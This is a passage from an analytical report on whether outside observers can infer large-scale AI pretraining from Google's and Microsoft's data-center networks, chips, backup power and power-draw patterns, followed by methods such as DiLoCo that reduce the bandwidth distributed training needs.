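- Virgo joins the pods to one another. One Virgo fabric can link 134,000 chips of the newest training type, equivalent to about 14 superpods of 9,600, with up to 47 petabits per second between its two halves.
- Jupiter, Google's older general-purpose network, connects the chips to storage and ordinary servers. Google also uses it to join sites for very large training runs.

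Virgo closely resembles the network that OpenAI and its partners designed. It has two tiers of switches and several independent planes, and its maximum size is within 3% of the 131,072 GPUs that OpenAI's eight-plane design can connect. This similarity, despite the companies' different chips, suggests that the needs of large synchronous jobs shaped both designs. Vahdat, Google's chief technologist for AI infrastructure, says in *Our eighth generation TPUs* that the company derived Virgo's bandwidth targets from the needs of training models with trillions of parameters.

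Vahdat and Lohmeyer (2026) say in *What's next in Google AI infrastructure* that Google can connect more than a million TPUs at several sites into one training cluster, which would take at least eight full Virgo fabrics. The figure comes from a product launch and describes what the system can do, not a run that Google has carried out. Google also offers Virgo with up to 960,000 NVIDIA GPUs across sites, so it expects to sell some of this capacity to customers.

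A Virgo fabric is fairly strong evidence that Google wants a building to be able to join large training runs, though Siman-Tov and Singh also recommend it for serving models because it delivers data quickly and predictably. The links between sites are much harder to interpret. Google Cloud says Jupiter networks support hundreds of services, billions of daily users and all of its cloud customers, along with very large training and inference systems. So an outsider who measured the capacity of a cable between two campuses couldn't tell how much of it was for gradients.

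Traffic figures have the same weakness. Koley and Singh report that traffic on Google's wide-area network grew tenfold between 2020 and 2025, or about 58% a year. Training across campuses may have contributed to that growth, but so did other traffic on a network that serves 43 cloud regions.

A link bought purely for AI may be used to move training data rather than to synchronize chips. Koley and Singh calculate that sending a petabyte of training data takes 22.2 hours at 100 gigabits per second and 0.7 hours at 3.2 terabits per second. A customer whose expensive chips would otherwise sit idle has good reason to pay for the faster connection, even if all its training happens in one building. Google sells such connections with capacities of up to a petabit per second.

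### Whether a training chip is better evidence than a link

Until 2026, Google used the same TPUs for training and inference, so knowing which TPUs a site had revealed little about its purpose. The eighth generation has separate designs, the TPU 8t for training and the TPU 8i for inference. *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) gives the specifications.

| | TPU 8t | TPU 8i |
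|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Large-scale pretraining | Inference and post-training, including reinforcement learning |
| Peak speed with 4-bit numbers | 12.6 quadrillion operations per second | 10.1 quadrillion operations per second |
| Main memory | 216 GB | 288 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 6.5 terabytes per second | 8.6 terabytes per second |
| Chips in the largest pod | 9,600 | 1,152 |

The pods differ more than the chips do. The 8t keeps the torus, which suits pretraining because the traffic is typically between neighboring chips. In a torus of 1,024 chips, data can need 16 hops to reach the farthest chip. The 8i uses a new layout that cuts this to seven, because mixture-of-experts models often send tokens between chips that are not neighbors, and extra hops make users wait longer for an answer.

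Vahdat notes that "both chips can run various workloads", and the specifications support this. The speed of generating an answer depends mostly on memory bandwidth, so an 8t should generate answers at about three quarters of the speed of an 8i. An 8i has 80% of the peak arithmetic speed of an 8t. The 8i's smaller pods would be awkward for pretraining a very large model, but Google pretrained Gemma on pods of only 256 chips.

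Still, a company with both chips available has little reason to fill a new site with the less suitable one. At Google, the choice of chip should therefore be better evidence of pretraining than the links. Suppose that 95% of its pretraining sites and 90% of its other large sites have fast links, and that the 8t predominates at 80% of pretraining sites and 20% of the others. These numbers are invented, but they reflect how common fast links are at Google. An observer who starts out 50% confident that a large site is for pretraining should move to only 51% after learning that it has fast links, but to 80% after learning instead that the 8t predominates there.

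The chips are weaker evidence about Google's own plans. *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* (Vahdat, 2026) reports that TPUs have nearly 100 customers, including frontier AI companies, and that some customers install them in their own data centers. So a hall of 8t chips in Ohio might be there for another company's pretraining, and Google's training chips can be installed at sites Google doesn't own.

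The distinction between the training and inference designs has also become less clear. In November 2026 Google added the TPU 8tx, which Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* presents as a system for secure and confidential inference. Its name suggests that it uses the 8t training chip, as does the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Google adds two new specialized chips for AI agents and security*, which describes the 8tx as replacing the Arm processors that manage the TPUs with AMD ones. If so, an observer who identified the chip but not the rest of the system could mistake an inference site for a pretraining site.

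A site full of 8i chips could be essential to developing a new model, because Google built the 8i for reinforcement learning as well as inference, and rollouts take up a growing share of model development. The choice of chip can help distinguish pretraining from reinforcement learning and inference, but it doesn't show whether a site helps develop models or only serves them.

### Two ways to misread Google

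Fast links between Google's campuses were poor evidence of pretraining. An observer relying on them would have been right in 2023, but would have reached the same conclusion in 2018, when Google already had a large private network and no Gemini. The difference by 2023 was the number of TPUs at the sites. By 2024, Patel and colleagues estimated that Google had deployed millions of liquid-cooled TPUs, drawing more than a gigawatt in total.

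New construction is better evidence of Google's training plans than links that have existed for years. Patel and colleagues found that Google was expanding the Nebraska campuses and upgrading their fiber at the same time. Both projects could be meant to support large training runs, but growth in Google's cloud business could also explain them.

Ranking companies by their largest single campus would have been a worse mistake, because it would have put Google well behind. Patel and colleagues expected Microsoft's planned campus in Wisconsin to be larger than all of Google's Ohio sites combined, yet Gemini Ultra set new records on 30 of the 32 benchmarks in Google's report. SemiAnalysis had to make an exception for Google for the same reason when it called Colossus 1 the largest single cluster in 2025.

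Analysts' definitions of a data center can hide such a cluster. Epoch AI generally groups buildings less than 10 km apart, so Council Bluffs and Papillion, which are about 24 km apart, would count as two data centers even if Google used them for the same training run. To estimate the largest run Google could attempt, an observer would have to add up the TPUs on all the campuses its network can join, then subtract those busy with other work. Outsiders can estimate the total from power and cooling equipment, but only Google knows how many TPUs are busy. Even a complete map of Google's own campuses would now leave out the roughly 110,000 GPUs it rents from SpaceX.

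## Microsoft Fairwater: a private network between Atlanta and Wisconsin

Google's links between campuses carry gradients alongside traffic from its other services, so they reveal little about its training plans. Microsoft built a separate long-distance network for its AI chips, connecting sites it calls Fairwater, and said in 2025 that it would use the network to train models across several states. It announced the site in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, in September 2025 and the one in Fayetteville, Georgia, near Atlanta, two months later, though the Atlanta site started running first.

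Outsiders therefore didn't have to guess the link's purpose. But Microsoft's executives also said the sites would serve models and generate data. The company's announcements also don't give the capacity of the route between Atlanta and Wisconsin, which is the figure an observer would most need.

### One flat network, and a petabit link to the neighbors

Scott Guthrie, who runs Microsoft's cloud business, presents the Atlanta site in Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (November 2025). He describes each Fairwater data center as "a single, coherent cluster" of Blackwell GPUs. Its network is "flat", with two tiers of switches joining all the GPUs, and each GPU can send 800 gigabits per second. The network runs MRC, the protocol Microsoft developed with OpenAI and others.

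Guthrie writes that such a network can join hundreds of thousands of GPUs. Lockwood infers in published notes on the design that Microsoft splits each switch port into slower ones, as OpenAI does. If each port were split eight ways, the network would again be limited to 131,072 GPUs at full speed.

Fairwater appears to exceed that limit. The buildings in Atlanta come in pairs, and Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* (2026) estimates that the first pair has the computing power of 388,000 H100s, or about 155,000 Blackwell GPUs. SemiAnalysis gives almost the same number, over 150,000, for what it counts as one building. Microsoft could put them all on one two-tier network by giving each lower switch more links to GPUs and fewer to the upper tier, but the upper tier could then carry only about 70% of the traffic the GPUs can send. In Microsoft's *Inside the world's most powerful AI datacenter*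 (September 2025), Guthrie promises full speed between all GPUs only within a "pod" of racks. This is not a major obstacle to pretraining, because the heaviest traffic stays inside racks.

Microsoft put the GPUs on two floors to shorten the cables between racks. If the building were square, moving half of its roughly 800,000 square feet upstairs would cut the longest cable run from about 550 meters to about 400, which saves less than a microsecond of latency. A second floor also puts more GPUs within the limited range of optical transceivers, which Lockwood gives as a benefit and which is probably more important.

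The second floor also made construction harder, because Microsoft had to support its weight and find routes for cables and coolant pipes. The Wisconsin site covers 315 acres, so Microsoft probably didn't add the floor for lack of land. A two-story GPU hall is therefore one of the few signs of a very large single network visible from outside.

A second Fairwater next door is not part of this flat network. In Dwarkesh Patel's *Satya Nadella*, a November 2025 interview and site tour, Guthrie said that "Fairwater 4", then under construction near the first Atlanta building, would connect to it over a "one petabit network". That is less than 1% of the about 124 petabits per second that the 155,000 GPUs in the first pair of buildings could send together. The two Fairwaters can still share a training job if they exchange only gradients or pipeline activations.

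### What the published figures describe

The Wisconsin site is roughly 700 miles from Atlanta, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Microsoft chose distant sites to draw on several sources of power without exhausting any one of them. It connects its AI sites with a dedicated fiber network that it calls the AI WAN.

Several numbers circulate about this network, and they measure different things.

| Figure | What it measures |
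|---|---|
| 120,000 miles | Fiber that Microsoft added across the United States in about a year |
| More than 2 petabits per second | Capacity of Microsoft's entire worldwide WAN in August 2025 |
| About 400 terabits per second | One fifth of that worldwide capacity, the amount that one AI WAN project reportedly added |
| 1 petabit per second | The network between neighboring Fairwater buildings in Atlanta |
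| Not in Microsoft's announcements | Capacity between Atlanta and Wisconsin |

The worldwide capacity comes from Converge Digest, which covered a Microsoft talk on its networks. In October 2025 Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, wrote that one AI WAN project had added capacity equal to a fifth of the company's global network, according to Blockchain News. Multiplying the two gives 400 terabits per second, which is valid only if both statements define capacity in the same way. Even then, the result would describe a project that covered much of North America, and the route from Atlanta to Wisconsin might have more or less capacity than that.

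The mileage is no better a guide to capacity. Guthrie calls the 120,000 miles new, but Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* (November 2025) says that some of the cables were built for the AI network and others were bought by Microsoft years earlier. Companies usually count fiber miles strand by strand, so a single 700-mile cable with 144 strands would come to about 100,000 miles. On Epoch AI's assumption that one pair of fibers carries 64 channels of 800 gigabits per second, a 400-terabit route needs only eight pairs, which over 700 miles is 11,200 miles of fiber, less than a tenth of what Microsoft added. A one-petabit route would need 20 pairs. Microsoft therefore has enough fiber for either, and the capacity depends mainly on how much equipment it has installed at the ends of the route and along it.

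### Ten trillion parameters over 700 miles

Suppose that Microsoft or a tenant trains a model with 10 trillion parameters at both sites, using data parallelism between them. At 16 bits per parameter, the gradient comes to 160 terabits. With two sites, the link has to carry one copy of it in each direction at every step:

**160 terabits / 400 terabits per second = 0.4 seconds**

**160 terabits / 1,000 terabits per second = 0.16 seconds**

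If the route is as indirect as the one in NVIDIA's test between Chicago and Virginia, signal delay adds about 24 milliseconds. The synchronization time would then be 0.42 seconds on the slower link and 0.18 on the faster one.

If the chips are idle during the whole exchange and the builder wants to lose no more than 5% of their time, a step must take at least 20 times as long as the exchange. Ignoring signal delay, a step must therefore take at least 8 seconds at 400 terabits per second, or 3.2 seconds at one petabit per second.

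Whether steps can last that long depends on the model. By Epoch AI's estimates for mid-2026, the two sites have a combined peak of about 2.4 × 10²¹ operations per second. At 30% utilization, they could process 12 million tokens per second with a dense model of 10 trillion parameters. They could process 18 times as many with a mixture-of-experts model of the same size that used one parameter in 18 for each token, the ratio in Epoch AI's 23-site example.

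| Link between sites | Shortest step for 5% overhead | Batch that fills it, dense model | Batch that fills it, mixture of experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 terabits per second | 8 s | 96 million tokens | 1.7 billion tokens |
| 1 petabit per second | 3.2 s | 38 million tokens | 690 million tokens |

The dense model needs batches close to the 63 million tokens that DeepSeek-V3 used. The mixture of experts is harder to train across two sites, because its gradient is just as large but the chips finish each batch much sooner. With 500 training tokens per active parameter, as Epoch AI assumes, it would train on 280 trillion tokens. For that many tokens, the square-root rule that Epoch AI extrapolated from the Cerebras experiments gives a critical batch size of about 410 million tokens. The two sites would compute a batch of that size in 1.9 seconds, and exchanging gradients would add 22% to that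 time at 400 terabits per second or 10% at one petabit per second.

Missing the 5% target would not make the link useless. The useful comparison is with training at Atlanta alone, where each step would take 3 seconds:

| Where the mixture of experts is trained | Length of the run |
|---|---|
| Atlanta alone | 24 days |
| Both sites, 400 terabits per second | 18 days |
| Both sites, 1 petabit per second | 16 days |
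| Both sites, with no delay at all | 15 days |

These figures leave out the exchange between the buildings in Atlanta, which would slow every case. They also assume that none of the communication overlaps with computation, whereas NVIDIA and Google both overlapped much of it.

So the run would finish almost six days sooner even with the slower link. But it would tie up a second site, which Epoch AI values at $14 billion, and the chips at both sites would spend more than a sixth of their time waiting. If the company has other work for Wisconsin, keeping the sites separate gets more done in total. Joining them makes sense when one model matters more than everything else the chips could do, or when a run would otherwise take many months.

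Pipeline parallelism would fit more easily within the slower link's capacity. If the model's layers were as wide as those of the largest Llama 3, sending activations between Atlanta and Wisconsin would require about 57 terabits per second in each direction, a seventh of 400 terabits per second.

Microsoft says the distributed network should support training even larger models, with hundreds of trillions of parameters. With 100 trillion parameters, the exchange alone would take 4 seconds at 400 terabits per second, so each step would have to last 80 seconds to keep the overhead at 5%. Synchronous data parallelism at that size would require either a much faster link or less data per exchange.

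### One large job and many other uses

In September 2025 Guthrie wrote that Microsoft designed the AI WAN for "large-scale distributed training across multiple, geographically diverse Azure regions". Two months later, Microsoft's Alistair Speirs described the sites as a network "supporting that one job". Mark Russinovich, the chief technology officer of Microsoft's Azure cloud, said that training now takes more than two data centers' worth of hardware and, of training across regions, that "nobody's really run into that problem yet". Google had already trained Gemini in several data centers, but probably within one region, so Russinovich may be right that nobody had trained across such long distances.

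In *Infinite scale*, by contrast, Guthrie stresses flexible use. He writes that training has changed from a single monolithic job into pretraining, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and synthetic data generation, and that the AI WAN lets Microsoft assign these jobs to whichever site has room. A Microsoft post on Azure's network likewise describes the AI WAN as a way to use pools of GPUs in different regions and connect them to ordinary cloud services.

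When Dwarkesh Patel asked whether the bandwidth was a bet on a huge model that would need two regions, Nadella said the goal was "to aggregate these flops for a large training job" and to combine sites. In the same answer, he said Microsoft would also use the chips to generate data and serve models, and that no single workload would occupy them forever.

These purposes are compatible because a network must be built for its most demanding job, but other work can keep it busy the rest of the time. A flat network is expensive to add to a finished building, and inference also runs well on a flat network. If Microsoft's customers pretrained across both sites for 100 days every year, the chips would still be free for other work 73% of the time.

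Nadella also has business reasons to avoid a site that can do only one thing. He said that if a company optimized its infrastructure for one model, a single new idea such as mixture of experts could make its "entire network topology" obsolete. He also did not want to be stuck with one generation of chips, or to be "a hoster for one company". Microsoft acted on this in the second half of 2024, when it dropped a number of data center leases. Giving up that capacity is better evidence that Microsoft cares about flexibility than a sentence in a blog post. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, who took part in the interview, said his firm had cut its forecast of Microsoft's 2028 capacity from 12 or 13 gigawatts to about 9.5.

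A company's desire for flexibility could explain why it linked its sites, but not why the link would be very large. If Atlanta updated a 10-trillion-parameter model and sent the new parameters to Wisconsin every ten minutes, so that the chips there could generate rollouts, the transfers would average 0.27 terabits per second, less than a thousandth of 400 terabits per second. Splitting inference between sites as Moonshot AI's engineers proposed would take about 18 terabits per second for 100,000 GPUs. Flexible use would therefore be enough to explain a route that carries 20 terabits per second, but synchronous training would be the most natural explanation for one that carries several hundred.

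The trade publication Data Center Frontier favors the smaller role. Its article *Microsoft’s Fairwater Atlanta and the Rise of the Distributed AI Supercomputer* suggests that pretraining typically stays at one site while reinforcement learning, evaluation and data generation move to wherever there is capacity. This would be a sensible way to run the sites because, as the calculation above shows, separate jobs waste less time. But the article was written partly with AI, cites no Microsoft source for this division of labor, and conflicts with what Nadella and Speirs said.

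Microsoft's growth target is a stronger reason to expect joint training. Guthrie told Patel that the company had tried to increase its training capacity tenfold every 18 to 24 months, and that the new Atlanta building offered ten times what OpenAI had used to train GPT-5. The next tenfold increase would be due between April and October 2027. By Epoch AI's projections, all the Fairwater buildings in Atlanta and Wisconsin together will have only about four times the computing power of the first two Atlanta buildings by then. To stay on target, Microsoft would have to combine both sites and add others.

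### GPUs without backup power

Data centers usually have batteries and diesel generators to keep them running when the grid fails. Microsoft left these out for the GPUs in Atlanta, along with the second power feed that servers normally have. It says this saved money and time.

At first sight this looks like a sign of training. A power failure during a training run sets the company back by the work done since the last checkpoint plus the time to restart, while a failure at a site that answers users' requests gives those users an error unless another site has spare chips.

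But Microsoft credits the local grid, not the workload. It expects the Atlanta site to have power 99.99% of the time, for the price of a site with power 99.9% of the time. That would mean about 53 minutes without power a year instead of almost nine hours. If five outages together lasted 53 minutes and each set a training run back another hour, the run would lose less than 0.1% of the year. A chatbot company could probably tolerate 53 minutes too, particularly if it could send requests elsewhere.

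Microsoft gave the Wisconsin site the same architecture and stated purpose as the Atlanta site. *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports backup generators at the Wisconsin site's first building, identified in satellite images from September 2025. If missing generators were a consequence of training, both sites should lack them, so the difference fits Microsoft's explanation about the grid better. The Wisconsin generators may support only the storage and cooling equipment, but satellite images can't show whether they do. In either case, generators are a poor guide to what the GPUs do.

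### Power that rises and falls with every step

Synchronous training also has an electrical signature. Engineers at Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA measured it during a large training job, as Choukse, Warrier and colleagues (2025), in *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters*, report. It arises in this way:

1. While the GPUs compute, each draws close to its maximum power.
2. When they stop to combine gradients, their power can fall almost to the idle level. The same happens when the job saves a checkpoint.
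3. Because all the GPUs work in lockstep, their power falls and rises at the same moment, so the individual changes add up instead of averaging out.
4. The cycle repeats with every step, from more than once a second to once every tens of seconds.

In a job on H100s, the power swings were concentrated between 0.2 and 3 cycles per second, a range that overlaps with some of the power grid's natural frequencies. Long transmission lines naturally oscillate below 1 cycle per second, and neighboring power plants can oscillate against each other at about 1 to 2.5. Turbine shafts have higher natural frequencies, starting at about 7. A load that pulses at one of these frequencies can make the oscillation grow.

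Choukse and colleagues cite an incident from January 2019, when an unstable power plant in Florida set off oscillations of this kind. The source was about 200 megawatts, and the oscillations stopped only when operators disconnected the plant. GPUs account for more than half the power of a GB200 server, so without smoothing, the power draw of a single job on all 636 megawatts of computing equipment in Atlanta could swing by around 300 megawatts.

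Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026) notes that training produces repeated power swings across a whole facility and that inference does not. Users send requests at different times, so the GPUs that answer them don't pause together. Over hours, however, training is the steadier load. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) describes it as steady and comparable to a large factory, while the load from live inference varies unpredictably.

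A utility with fast meters could therefore recognize a large synchronous job and estimate the length of each step from the interval between dips. It might also detect a job that spans two sites. If Atlanta and Wisconsin were combining gradients for the same model, their power would dip together at every step, which two unrelated jobs would be unlikely to do for long. These shared dips would be evidence of what the sites were running, not just of what their buildings and cables make possible.

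But builders have strong reasons to hide the signature from the grid, and Choukse and colleagues tested three ways to do so:

| Method | How it works | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Runs meaningless calculations on GPUs whenever their activity drops | Slows training by less than 5% and wastes energy |
| Settings in the GPU | Keeps each chip's power above a floor, at most 90% of its maximum | 10.5% more energy in a simulation of the measured job |
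| Batteries or similar storage in the racks | Charges while the GPUs communicate and discharges while they compute | Extra equipment and space |

None of these methods was enough in every case. With GPU settings, power use still swings by at least 20% of the maximum, because chips can briefly exceed their rated power by 10%. A 100-megawatt job would therefore break a utility's 10-megawatt limit on such swings. Choukse and colleagues recommend combining storage with one of the other methods.

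Microsoft says it developed all three kinds for Fairwater. A company that only served models would have no reason to use a tenth more energy to keep its power steady, so this is fairly good evidence that Microsoft expects large synchronous jobs. But those jobs could run inside a single building as easily as across states, and fine-tuning or the model updates in reinforcement learning could also cause smaller power swings.

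The precautions also make power swings less informative to outsiders. Large swings would suggest synchronous training, but a steady load could mean either inference or well-smoothed training. Meters that record less often might still help, since a site that serves live users should be busier at some hours than at others. But an operator can reduce that variation by generating rollouts or training data when few users are online.

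### What has been running since 2025

Microsoft opened the first two buildings in Atlanta in October 2025. In November it described the Atlanta and Wisconsin sites as "directly connected", but Wisconsin had no working cluster until its first building started up in April 2026. *Microsoft Finishes Constructing Mount Pleasant Data Center, Plans More* (Lehr, 2026) reports that the building was fully operational by late June. No job could have spanned the two Fairwater sites before April 2026, although Microsoft had also connected Atlanta to older AI supercomputers.

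| Site | Running since | Power for computing equipment | Computing power in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta, buildings 1 and 2 | October 2025 | 321 MW | 388,000 |
| Atlanta, buildings 3 and 4 | June 2026 | 315 MW | 381,000 |
| Wisconsin, building 1 | April 2026 | 369 MW | 446,000 |

These are Epoch AI's estimates. The third and fourth buildings in Atlanta are probably the "Fairwater 4" that Guthrie pointed out to Patel. Two more buildings are going up on the same campus, but Epoch AI doesn't know whether Microsoft will be their tenant.

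When Microsoft finished the Wisconsin building, its president, Brad Smith, said it contained the world's most powerful supercomputer, according to WisBusiness' *Microsoft brings online ‘world’s most powerful supercomputer’ in Mount Pleasant* (2026). The Atlanta campus as a whole was already larger, as were Colossus 2 and Abilene, so Smith's claim can be true only if it refers to a single network. On that basis, the Wisconsin building has about 15% more computing power than either pair in Atlanta. As with Colossus, outsiders can't verify a record that depends on how the chips are connected.

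Sources differ on who uses the sites. Microsoft names OpenAI, its own AI Superintelligence Team and its Copilot products. SiliconANGLE adds the French company Mistral and Elon Musk's xAI as expected customers in Atlanta. SemiAnalysis describes Wisconsin as fully dedicated to OpenAI and says Atlanta was also built for it. Epoch AI lists OpenAI and Microsoft as "likely" users of both. A single-tenant site would be less flexible than Guthrie's post suggests, but the tenant could still switch it between training and inference.

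OpenAI is the best-documented user because it has confirmed that it trains frontier models on Fairwater supercomputers. But its 75,000-GPU pretraining run, wherever it took place, would have filled only half of one pair of buildings in Atlanta, so it needed neither the petabit link nor the AI WAN.

Neither Microsoft's announcements nor Epoch AI's histories of the two sites mention a job that ran in Atlanta and Wisconsin at once. Nadella told Patel that with the WAN "you literally run a training job with all of them getting aggregated", but he said this five months before the Wisconsin building started up, so he was describing the plan. The lack of reports since then is weak evidence that no such job has taken place, because AI companies often wait until a model is released to describe its training, and even then they rarely name the sites. A run that started when Wisconsin became fully operational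 would also have had less than six months to finish and lead to a released model by early December 2026.

The value of joining these sites will also change as Wisconsin grows. In mid-2026, Wisconsin could add 58% to the computing power of a run in Atlanta. Lehr reports that Microsoft plans to complete a second building in Wisconsin by 2028, though Epoch AI expects it in early 2027. Lehr also reports that the village of Mount Pleasant has approved plans for up to 15 more. If nine of those are running by May 2028, as Epoch AI projects, Wisconsin will have the computing power of 4.5 million H100s. Today's Atlanta site would then add only 17% to a run there, and the short links between neighboring buildings in Mount Pleasant would matter more.

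## Training that works over slow links

Microsoft could use its Atlanta and Wisconsin sites to develop one model even if the link between them had only a hundredth of the bandwidth that synchronous pretraining would need. It could generate rollouts for reinforcement learning at one site and update the model at the other, or it could pretrain at both sites and combine the results only occasionally. Both methods send so little data between the sites that an outsider could easily mistake it for ordinary cloud traffic.

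### Rollouts in a second data center

Reinforcement learning repeats a loop:

1. Rollout chips run the current model and generate many attempts at a set of tasks.
2. Human raters, another model or a set of fixed rules score the attempts.
3. Training chips compute a gradient from the scored attempts and update the model.
4. The training chips send the new weights (another word for the model's parameters) to the rollout chips, and the loop starts again.

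*TensorHub* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that generating rollouts can take more than 90% of the time, so companies look across their data centers for extra rollout chips. They often buy GPUs in batches, and the ones best suited to inference may be in a different data center from the training chips.

The attempts are text and use little bandwidth. Ten million tokens per second, at 32 bits each, come to only 0.32 gigabits per second. The weights of a large model, by contrast, can take up several terabytes. A rollout chip can't use a half-updated model, so it may sit idle until all the new weights arrive.

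Ye and colleagues, from the Chinese company ByteDance and the University of Wisconsin-Madison, measured this wait in a test published in April 2026. They trained a model with 9 billion parameters on 16 GPUs in one data center and used 8 GPUs in another for extra rollouts. Each machine had a 200-gigabit-per-second connection to the other site. With the usual method, the four copies of the model at the second site fetched the new weights separately and competed for the same connection. Every rollout GPU waited 7.8 seconds in a 68-second step.

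TensorHub, the researchers' system, sends the weights between the data centers only once. The first copy of the model received them in 2.5 seconds, and the others then fetched them over the fast local network in 0.45 seconds. This shortened the step to 60 seconds. In another version, the weights first arrive in the machine's ordinary memory while its GPUs keep working, so the first copy pauses for only 0.21 seconds. The rollout GPUs' total waiting time fell by a factor of up to 19. The model was small, but ByteDance also uses TensorHub in production.

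For the 10-trillion-parameter model in the Fairwater example, the weights come to 160 terabits, the same as the gradient. But the system has far longer to send them. The first line below is for new weights once a minute, and the second is for combining gradients in a quarter of a second:

**160 terabits / 60 seconds ≈ 2.7 terabits per second**

**160 terabits / 0.25 seconds = 640 terabits per second**

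Four ports of 800 gigabits per second could carry the weights, while the gradients would need 800 such ports at each end.

When the transfer is spread over a minute, the rollout chips keep working with an older version of the model until it finishes. Epoch AI describes this as common practice, with rollouts often two to five updates behind. Prime Intellect trained the 32-billion-parameter model INTELLECT-2 this way, using rollouts from more than 800 machines connected over the internet. The rollout machines used four times as much computing power as the machines that updated the model.

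Engineers can shrink the transfer much further by having the training chips send only the weights that changed, along with their positions. The rollout chips can then rebuild the new model exactly. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SparseRL-Sync*, observed that more than 99% of the weights often stay exactly the same from one update to the next. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) attributes this to rounding, since reinforcement learning changes most weights by less than the smallest difference a 16-bit number can represent at that weight's size.

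Hu and colleagues estimate from a simplified model that this reduces the data about 100-fold. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity* reports a reduction of more than 100-fold in a live run over the public internet, with no effect on training. With that reduction, the 10-trillion-parameter model would need about 27 gigabits per second. *AReaL-DTE* (2026) describes a system that can pass such updates between clusters through shared storage. From outside, this would probably look like any customer saving and loading files.

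However, the chips that update the model still have to combine their gradients, and for a large model this can be a big synchronous job. A builder who plans only reinforcement learning may therefore want a coherent cluster for the updates, even if the rollouts run elsewhere. Also splitting the updates between two sites would require a faster link. If the 10-trillion-parameter model is updated once a minute and the gradient exchange gets 5% of that time, the link would have to carry about 53 terabits per second. That is a twelfth of the pretraining figure and 20 times what sending the weights alone requires.

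### DiLoCo: hundreds of steps between exchanges

In 2023 Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a way to pretrain a model with far fewer exchanges, called DiLoCo, for "distributed low-communication" training. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) traces the idea to federated learning, in which many consumer devices each train a model on their own data and share only the resulting changes. DiLoCo works as follows:

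1. Every site starts with the same parameters and its own share of the training data.
2. Each site trains alone for a number of ordinary steps, called inner steps. Its chips combine gradients with one another at every step, but not with other sites.
3. Each site subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with. The difference, called the outer gradient, sums up everything that site changed.
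4. The sites average their outer gradients and apply the result to the shared starting parameters. This is the outer step, after which all the sites hold the same model again.

Simply averaging the sites' parameters would also work, but Douillard and colleagues got much better models by adding momentum, which carries part of each outer step into the next.

An outer gradient has as many numbers as an ordinary gradient, but sites that exchange one only every 500 inner steps send a five-hundredth as much data in total. Douillard and colleagues found that training could work at this interval with only a small loss of quality. The loss occurs because the sites' copies of the model diverge between exchanges as each trains on its own data, so the average of their changes differs slightly from what synchronous training would have produced.

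Splitting training across more sites hurts the model more. Epoch AI calculates from the experiments in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* that going from one site to eight hurts the model as much as cutting its training compute by a factor of 1.5. If the same trend continued to 10,000 sites, they would need six times as much compute as a central cluster to match its quality. Two sites would need only about 14% more by the same trend. A company with two or three huge campuses would therefore lose much less from splitting up its training than a network of thousands of volunteers would.

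The original method also sends the whole model at once, so the link must be fast for a short time and then sits idle. Streaming DiLoCo, which the same researchers published in 2025, divides the parameters into fragments and sends them at different times while training continues. Epoch AI estimates that this, combined with 4-bit numbers, cuts the bandwidth needed about 100-fold compared with ordinary data parallelism.

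### Google's version without lockstep

Streaming DiLoCo still requires every site to wait for the slowest one. In April 2026 Google published a version without this requirement. Each site, or "learner", sends its fragments to a central program that runs on ordinary processors. The program waits for a short grace period, then merges the fragments that have arrived, giving more weight to learners that have processed more text. A learner that breaks down misses some merges and catches up later, while the others continue.

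*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* compares this method, using eight learners, with synchronous data parallelism. The table shows average benchmark scores in runs without hardware failures.

| Model and training data | Text, synchronous | Text, Decoupled DiLoCo | Images, synchronous | Images, Decoupled DiLoCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, 5 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens | 70.1 | 69.8 | 58.7 | 58.8 |
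| Mixture of experts, 2.8 billion parameters used per token, 170 billion tokens | 68.4 | 67.9 | 54.9 | 55.1 |

The two methods also performed about equally well on a dense model with 9 billion parameters. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that in simulations with eight data centers, its method needed 0.84 gigabits per second of bandwidth and the synchronous method needed 198. Google also trained a model with 12 billion parameters across four US regions, more than 20 times faster than it could have with conventional synchronization. The links between regions ran at 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Douillard notes that existing internet connections between data centers can reach such speeds, so Google would not have to build new ones.

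In these experiments, each learner exchanged one of 24 fragments at every step. If a 10-trillion-parameter model took 2 seconds per step, the same pattern would need about 3.3 terabits per second in each direction. That is less than a hundredth of the 400 terabits per second that Microsoft's AI network project may have added. A large inference service split between sites could need more bandwidth than this kind of pretraining, so an observer could not tell the two apart by the link's capacity.

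Google also had reasons unrelated to distance to develop the method. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips, each failing once a year on average, Decoupled DiLoCo did useful work 88% of the time, compared with 58% for a synchronous run that could drop broken groups of chips. It also matched the quality of its own lockstep version on a mixture of two TPU generations, even though the slowest learners were at least 18% slower than the fastest. A company with a mixture of chips like SpaceX's might use it for that reason alone, even inside a single campus whose network is fast enough for synchronous training.

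Other experiments found a clearer drop in quality. *AutoLoCo* (2026) adjusts the time between exchanges during the run, which cut their number to 73, compared with 100 for DiLoCo. Its loss on unseen text was 2.784, slightly better than DiLoCo's 2.802 but worse than the 2.723 of ordinary data parallelism. The AutoLoCo model gave the correct next token about 6% less probability, on a geometric average, than the model trained with ordinary data parallelism. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) reduces waiting further by letting the sites agree only approximately, and reports results that are comparable or nearly identical to DiLoCo's.

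Benchmark scores are a coarser measure than loss, so Google's results may hide a small gap of the same kind. The Google team also finds that its method performs better relative to synchronous training as models grow, which would make it most suitable for the largest runs. But the biggest model it trained this way is about a thousandth the size of a 10-trillion-parameter model, so applying the trend at that scale means extrapolating far beyond the evidence.

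### Smaller sites and home computers

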